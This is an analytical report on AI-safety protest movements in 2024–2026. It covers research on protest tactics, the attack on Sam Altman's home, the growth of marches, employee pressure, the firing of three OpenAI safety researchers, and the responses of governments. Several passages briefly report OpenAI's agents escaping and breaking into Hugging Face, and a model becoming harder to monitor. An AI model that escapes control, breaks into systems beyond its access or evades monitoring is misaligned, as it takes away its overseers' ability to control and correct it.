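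Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) compared British polling from just before and just after a wave of Just Stop Oil protests in 2022. Support for the more moderate group Friends of the Earth rose from 50.4% to 53.7%, according to Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review* (2026). The fund pays for disruptive climate activism, so it has an interest in the result. A before-and-after comparison also cannot rule out that other news caused part of the rise.

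### Violent and nonviolent protest in the 1960s

*Agenda Seeding* (2020), by the political scientist Omar Wasow, examines votes rather than what people say shortly after reading a few paragraphs in an experiment. It covers Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Counties near nonviolent protests moved towards the Democrats in presidential elections by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points, and newspapers and members of Congress gave civil rights more attention. The effect on coverage was strongest when police or vigilantes attacked the protesters.

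When protesters started the violence, newspapers and politicians talked more about crime and disorder. Wasow used rainfall in April 1968, after the murder of Martin Luther King, to separate the effect of violence from the effect of whatever made a place violent. April rain keeps people off the streets but should have little direct effect on how they vote in November. He estimated that the violent protests moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 percentage points, probably enough to give Richard Nixon the presidency.

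Civil rights protesters gained sympathy when Americans saw peaceful people being beaten. Activists who shout at an engineer outside an office risk making the engineer look like the victim. But the comparison has limits, because the civil rights movement had millions of people with grievances of their own, and racial prejudice also affected how white voters reacted to Black protesters.

### How the findings fit together

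Much of the apparent contradiction between studies disappears when each outcome is considered separately. A commuter stuck behind a blockade can despise Just Stop Oil, think better of Friends of the Earth and not change their mind about oil. Dashes mark outcomes that were not among a study's main findings.

| Study | Support for the group using harsh tactics | Support for moderates | Support for the cause |
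|---|---|---|---|
| Feinberg and colleagues | Fell | — | Fell in five of six experiments |
| Simpson and colleagues | Fell | Rose slightly | No measurable change |
| Ostarek and colleagues | — | Rose | — |
| *Extreme Protest Tactics* | Fell | No measurable change | Fell |
| Nylund and colleagues | Fell | — | No measurable change |

The evidence in the left-hand column consistently shows that people who use harsh tactics become less popular. The researchers still disagree about the other two columns. The French experiment found harm to the cause where Simpson and colleagues found none, and measuring different outcomes cannot explain this. The two studies involved different movements, countries and tactics. They also used different baselines, and the French experiment's was seeing no protest at all.

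These experiments also leave out publicity. Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, objects that they show the moderate and the radical protest to equal numbers of people, although newspapers cover the radical one far more. Suppose a march reaches 1 million people and wins over 3% of them, or 30,000. A blockade that wins over only 1% but reaches 20 million gains 200,000. The extra coverage helps only if the blockade wins over more people than it repels. If it repels 1% on balance, it loses 200,000 people, compared with 10,000 if it had reached only as many as the march.

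Researchers disagree on whether harsh tactics win over or put off the average viewer. Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports preliminary results from a test of British adults' reactions to 100 real news articles. The articles were chosen at random from two years of coverage, with widely read ones more likely to be picked. The results were more favourable to activists than those of most experiments with invented protests, possibly because real articles also explain the issue and quote the protesters. Any backlash may also fade. Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* found that disruptive protests could make people less sympathetic to animals at first, but cites the group's other research suggesting that this did not last.

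The left-hand column matters most for a campaign of stigma. An unpopular group can still get an issue into the news, and its moderate allies may benefit. But stigma works only if ordinary people join in the condemnation, and they are unlikely to take moral instruction from activists they do not identify with. Miller's plan therefore depends on the kind of support that harsh tactics tend to reduce.

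### What nobody has tested on AI

Nobody seems to have published an experiment on public reactions to AI protests, let alone to the shaming of individual engineers. Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal, offers to test messages about AI risk, which would help but would not settle whether harsh tactics win or lose public support.

Kylie Fuller and Robb Willer studied protests by Animal Rising and Just Stop Oil and ran two experiments in Britain. They found that people turned against disruptive protesters whose action had no clear connection to their cause, although such protests often attracted more coverage and donations. AI protesters may therefore have an advantage over the climate activists who threw soup at a Van Gogh, because a blockade outside OpenAI is clearly connected to their cause. The connection might be less clear if they shamed a junior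 employee, because onlookers would have to understand what that person does and why it is dangerous.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man at OpenAI's offices, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building, according to The Next Web's *Police arrest 20-year-old after Molotov cocktail thrown* (2026). Nobody was hurt. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that the man is charged with attempted murder. At his court appearance in July, the judge scheduled a preliminary hearing and more details emerged about his mental health, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

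Some online commentators called the man a PauseAI activist. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says he joined its public chat server about two years before the attack. PauseAI told reporters that none of his 34 messages there explicitly called for violence, though one had been flagged as "ambiguous". Posting on a public server shows that he had contact with the movement, but not that it directed or encouraged him.

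PauseAI condemned the attack on Sam Altman's home and "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment", and wished Altman and his family safety and peace. Stop AI also condemned the violence. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026).

The attack does not seem to have made Americans more relaxed about AI. The share who thought AI was moving too fast was almost the same in September as in February, though the two polls offered different answer options and much else had happened in between, including the escape of OpenAI's agents. People can evidently condemn an attack on a chief executive and still want the company to slow down. These polls did not measure whether people came to think worse of PauseAI.

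### Whether words share the blame

Hours after the attack, Altman published a photograph of his husband and their small child in a blog post about the threats against him. He urged people to tone down their rhetoric about AI, according to The Next Web's *Two arrested after gunfire near Sam Altman's home, days after Molotov attack* (2026). Two days later, police arrested two other people after shots were fired near the house. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* notes that the attack also raised questions about the pitfalls of building an activist movement around AI safety.

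Campaigners have a good reply to the broadest version of this complaint, which is that warning of extinction encourages violence. If AI might kill everyone, people have to be able to say so, and Altman and Amodei have said it themselves. An executive's calm estimate of the risk could lead a disturbed listener to violence as easily as an activist's speech could. Companies also have an interest in treating fierce criticism as dangerous, because that would let them avoid answering it.

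The reply is weaker when it comes to condemning individuals. Unlike a general warning about superintelligence, calling a named executive a mass murderer singles out a person and suggests that ordinary restraint no longer applies to them. This can make violence more likely even if the speaker sincerely rejects it.

One case is not enough to show whether hostile language led to an attack. Suppose that such language doubled each listener's chance of attacking someone, from one in 100 million to two in 100 million. Among 100 million listeners, the expected number of attacks would rise from one to two, but no investigator could tell which attack the language had caused. The same arithmetic would apply to heated language about abortion, immigration or war, which most people accept as part of politics despite the risk.

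The accused man's contact with PauseAI is therefore weak evidence on whether moral condemnation causes violence. It does show that a movement with an open forum will attract people it cannot vet. PauseAI's rule against attacking people's character would be a sensible precaution even if it had made no difference in this case, because campaigners can criticise a company's decisions just as strongly without personal attacks.

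## What public pressure on AI developers has done so far

Campaigners have been protesting against AI developers since 2023, and companies and governments have changed course several times since then. These changes are usually easy to identify, but it is much harder to tell whether public pressure caused them, because the protests grew in the same year that OpenAI's agents escaped and AI researchers made headlines by warning of extinction.

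### From two people to a thousand

PauseAI UK held its first protest outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. According to *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026), only two people came, including Joseph Miller, who now directs the group.

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a founder of Stop AI, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi did the same outside DeepMind's in London. Trazzi wanted DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to promise publicly that the company would stop releasing frontier models if its rivals did too. Hassabis made no such promise. Four months later he said at the World Economic Forum that he favoured slower AI development, but he had already signed a public statement in 2023 about the risk of extinction from AI, so there is little reason to credit the hunger strikers with his position.

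The marches came next. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 people on 28 February 2026, when protesters walked from OpenAI's London office to those of Google and Meta and asked the companies' chief executives to support a pause publicly. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) remembered "thousands". The lower figure is more believable, since organisers rarely undercount their own marches. It was a mixed crowd. Maxime Fournes of PauseAI told them that they had different concerns, including safety, labour, art and democracy, but had all concluded that AI should slow down, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*

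The American walkout on 20 October took place in more locations but drew smaller crowds. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reports rallies across 50 cities and college campuses, but about two dozen protesters outside OpenAI's office. Dozens of students took part at one New York campus, according to News 12 Westchester's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026). If two dozen people at each site was typical, about 1,200 would have joined nationwide.

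PauseAI drew around 1,000 people to a rally in London on 21 November and called it the group's largest so far (Mills, 2026, *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*). The Venezuelan newspaper CiudadCCS gives a similar figure and says most of the marchers were young (*Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*). The Turkish news site Haberler reported only "hundreds" (*Londra'da yüzlerce eylemci yapay zeka düzenlemesi için Downing Sokağı'na yürüdü*, 2026).

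| Date | Protest | People |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Google DeepMind, London | 2 |
| September 2025 | Hunger strikes, San Francisco and London | A handful |
| 28 February 2026 | March past AI companies, London | More than 300 |
| 17 September 2026 | Rally at a technology conference, San Francisco | About two dozen |
| 20 October 2026 | Walkout, outside OpenAI in San Francisco | About two dozen |
| 21 November 2026 | March to Downing Street, London | About 1,000 |
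| 5 December 2026 | Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug march to Downing Street, London | Hundreds |

Attendance at PauseAI's London marches doubled about every five months between February and November. At that rate, a march would reach a million people, roughly the size of the 1982 rally against nuclear weapons in Central Park, in early 2031. This projection is unreliable because it rests on only two marches and support has grown in bursts. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK within days in September. If 20,000 joined, at most one in twenty of them marched in November.

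The protests have hardly grown in San Francisco, where many of the engineers live. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about as many people in September as KQED did in October. Geoffrey Miller's plan depends on developers facing disapproval from people around them, but they can easily ignore two dozen strangers outside the office. The two latest London marches ended at Downing Street and were aimed more at politicians than at engineers.

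### What employees have won

Employees have won clearer concessions than marchers, though not always lasting ones. In 2017 Google began helping the US Defense Department analyse drone footage with AI under Project Maven. About 4,000 employees signed a protest letter and around a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons. Pressure clearly caused this decision, as Gizmodo reported that the head of Google's cloud business had told staff the backlash was terrible for the company.

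The contract Google gave up was reportedly worth only about $9 million, less than 0.01% of its parent company's revenue that year, although executives had hoped for much more military work. The Pentagon continued the programme with other contractors, including Palantir. In 2024 Google dismissed about 50 workers after sit-ins against a contract with the Israeli government. In February 2025, less than seven years after promising not to develop AI for weapons, it dropped the promise, citing global competition over AI.

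In February 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees then signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, urging their own leaders to refuse too. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately. It said the agreement ruled out both uses, and after an outcry it added more explicit limits on domestic surveillance. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". The letter did not prevent the deal, but pressure from staff and customers probably improved the deal's wording.

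Resignations have had similarly modest effects. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligence, left in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power (Axios, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024). OpenAI set up a new safety committee that month but broke up his team. A former researcher told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of its AGI safety staff had left by August.

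Publicity got OpenAI to change its exit agreements. The Decoder, citing Vox, reported that departing employees who criticised the company risked losing shares potentially worth millions. Within about a week of Vox's report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce these terms. Like the factories that Johnson studied, OpenAI was accused of a specific, embarrassing practice that it could fix quickly and cheaply.

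OpenAI reorganised its later safety teams despite the resignations and the escape of its agents. At the end of July 2026, soon after disclosing the escape, it closed the team that assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. Senior staff in other teams took over the work, so the closure does not show that OpenAI abandoned it.

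### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of the July escape, in which the agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

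OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said in a statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details.

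The researchers set out their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni. They deny leaking a story to the press about OpenAI's Astra model becoming harder to monitor, and say they believe they stayed within the mandates of their jobs. Each also describes a separate dispute:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it objected to how he had communicated with METR. He replied publicly that talking to METR was his job.
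- Wang says OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she says, she told the executive within minutes.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable, so that people can monitor it. He says board members and senior executives knew about this work and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

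Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Someone can do valuable safety work and still break a confidentiality rule, and a company can enforce such a rule selectively. In 2024, OpenAI had also fired two safety researchers over alleged leaks, as The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* describes.

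Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could make other employees more cautious. The letter says that former colleagues have become afraid to speak, though its evidence is the impression of three people with a grievance. It also says that 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, up from 330 on the day the statement appeared. Signing a statement that the company endorses is much safer than sharing information with an outside investigator, who may need it to find out how dangerous a model is.

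This also complicates the argument about which staff stigma would drive away, because a company can lose its most careful people even without pressure from campaigners. If OpenAI's remaining safety staff can no longer work openly with outsiders, they will contribute less than Shlegeris assumes when he says that ten careful people are much better than none.

### Have recruits, money and customers left?

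Geoffrey Miller predicted that stigma would deprive AI developers of recruits, investors and suppliers. By late 2026 there was no sign of an exodus, and companies were still competing fiercely for experienced researchers. In January three members of the founding team at Thinking Machines returned to OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026). CiudadCCS cites a British government study that counted 130,400 AI-related jobs in the country in 2025, 51% more than a year earlier. Most of those jobs have little to do with superintelligence, and the count predates the large marches, so it shows only that AI in general was not short of workers.

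Stigma could still deter certain people. The selection model predicts that graduates who worry about extinction would be the first to turn down OpenAI, but outsiders could not see this if the company hired other people for the same jobs. Better evidence would be the share of job offers that candidates reject and their reasons, but the companies publish neither.

Investors have shown little hesitation about funding AI developers. On 27 February 2026, the day before the London march, OpenAI announced $110 billion in new funding. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion that month and at more than $1 trillion later in the year. CTech reports that OpenAI was preparing for a stock market listing that could value it at $1 trillion, while executives were leaving and the public was learning about its escaped agents.

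These figures rule out the collapse in funding that Miller imagined, but not a smaller penalty. If Anthropic's valuation already reflected the 15 to 20% discount that Hong and Kacperczyk found for sin stocks, the company would have been worth about $1.2 trillion without the discount. Nobody could detect that difference in a company whose value had more than doubled within a year.

Suppliers have strengthened their ties to the developers. Amazon, which sells computing power, and Nvidia together provided $80 billion of OpenAI's February funding. Suppliers that have invested in a developer lose money if others shun it.

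Developers have had more trouble finding places to build data centres. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition, counted $98 billion in American projects that were blocked or delayed between late March and June 2025. That is probably the largest material effect of public pressure on the industry so far. But residents mostly objected to noise, water use and electricity bills, and a company that fails to get permission in one county can try another.

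Some customers left OpenAI over its Pentagon agreement. Removals of the ChatGPT app in the United States rose by 295% in a day, according to the analytics firm Sensor Tower. This could still be a small share of users. If one in a thousand normally deletes the app on a given day, the surge would have raised that to about four in a thousand. Many people switched to Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users that September, up from just over 800 million a year earlier.

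The most prominent customer to abandon an AI developer in 2026 was the US government, which left because the developer was too restrictive. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused the Pentagon's terms. Developers can therefore also lose customers by limiting what their models may do, and pressure from campaigners would have to outweigh that loss.

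Protest on its present scale has not deprived the industry of the resources it needs, but we cannot infer from this what would happen if most people came to see working in it as shameful. Most protesters have asked companies or governments to change their policies, and very few people outside the movement have shunned an engineer.

### Courts and governments

On 12 November 2026, several nonprofits also sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. The plaintiffs include Public Citizen, which Irreplaceable lists as a partner in the October walkout. According to Claims Journal, the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Even if the nonprofits lose, they may obtain the companies' internal documents,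 as the states that sued tobacco companies did.

The White House acted faster but asked for much less. On 14 September 2026 Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". Fifteen days later he signed an accord of voluntary commitments with AI companies. In December, according to Reuters, the White House said six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The accord could make it easier to tell whether a developer is behaving recklessly, but it does not limit what anyone may build.

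IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026) reported in September that more than 70 British parliamentarians had urged the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support international safeguards on superintelligence. On 30 November, nine days after PauseAI's march to his door, Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will promote during its 2027 G20 presidency. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, but he did not propose a pause.

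The march may have encouraged Burnham, but it is unlikely to explain the proposal. Governments rarely prepare an international initiative in nine days, and parliamentarians had been pressing for safeguards for much longer. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had supported a campaign by the advocacy group ControlAI. The group worked largely by briefing politicians privately, which attracts less attention than a march but may have done more to prepare Parliament for the events of 2026.

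Both governments chose measures that leading developers could accept. Amodei and Altman had already asked for government help with pacing, and Altman promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators lasting, employee-like access to OpenAI. Campaigners who demanded a pause may have made audits and principles look moderate, as the theory of the radical flank effect predicts. The companies' lobbying would also explain the governments' choices, and nobody has separated the effects of the two.

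### Incidents and insiders

The order of events in 2026 suggests that developers did more than protesters to change the public mood. OpenAI disclosed the escape of its agents on 21 July, and employees across the industry published *Pacing the Frontier* a week later. METR released its report on the escape in late August. In early September Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, said he personally put the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026). PauseAI UK's surge in sign-ups came straight afterwards.

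Joseph Miller gave much the same explanation, telling Foot that the group had grown steadily for three years until everything "completely changed" within a week, once people heard that AI researchers really believed AI could kill them. Campaigners had been giving that warning since 2023, but it persuaded far more people to act when it came from inside the industry. This supports Knight's view that the movement needs the developers as witnesses.

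Insiders also supplied some of the movement's new vocabulary. Korbak and colleagues credit Wang with coining the term "pacing" while she worked at OpenAI. But outsiders had spent years asking for a pause, which may have helped make the milder term seem reasonable.

The share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast barely changed between February and late September, but more people signed up, marched or contacted their representatives. People who already held that view may have needed only a reason to treat the issue as urgent. Mad cow disease gave Europeans such a reason when they were deciding what to think about GM food.

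The incidents and warnings gave people a reason to protest, but local organisers seem to have had a large influence on whether they did. People in London and San Francisco heard about the same rogue agents and the same 10% chance of extinction, yet about 1,000 joined the November march in London and only about two dozen stood outside OpenAI in October. London's organisers had three years of experience and were promoting a single Saturday event, while the American walkout took place on a Tuesday and was split across 50 places.
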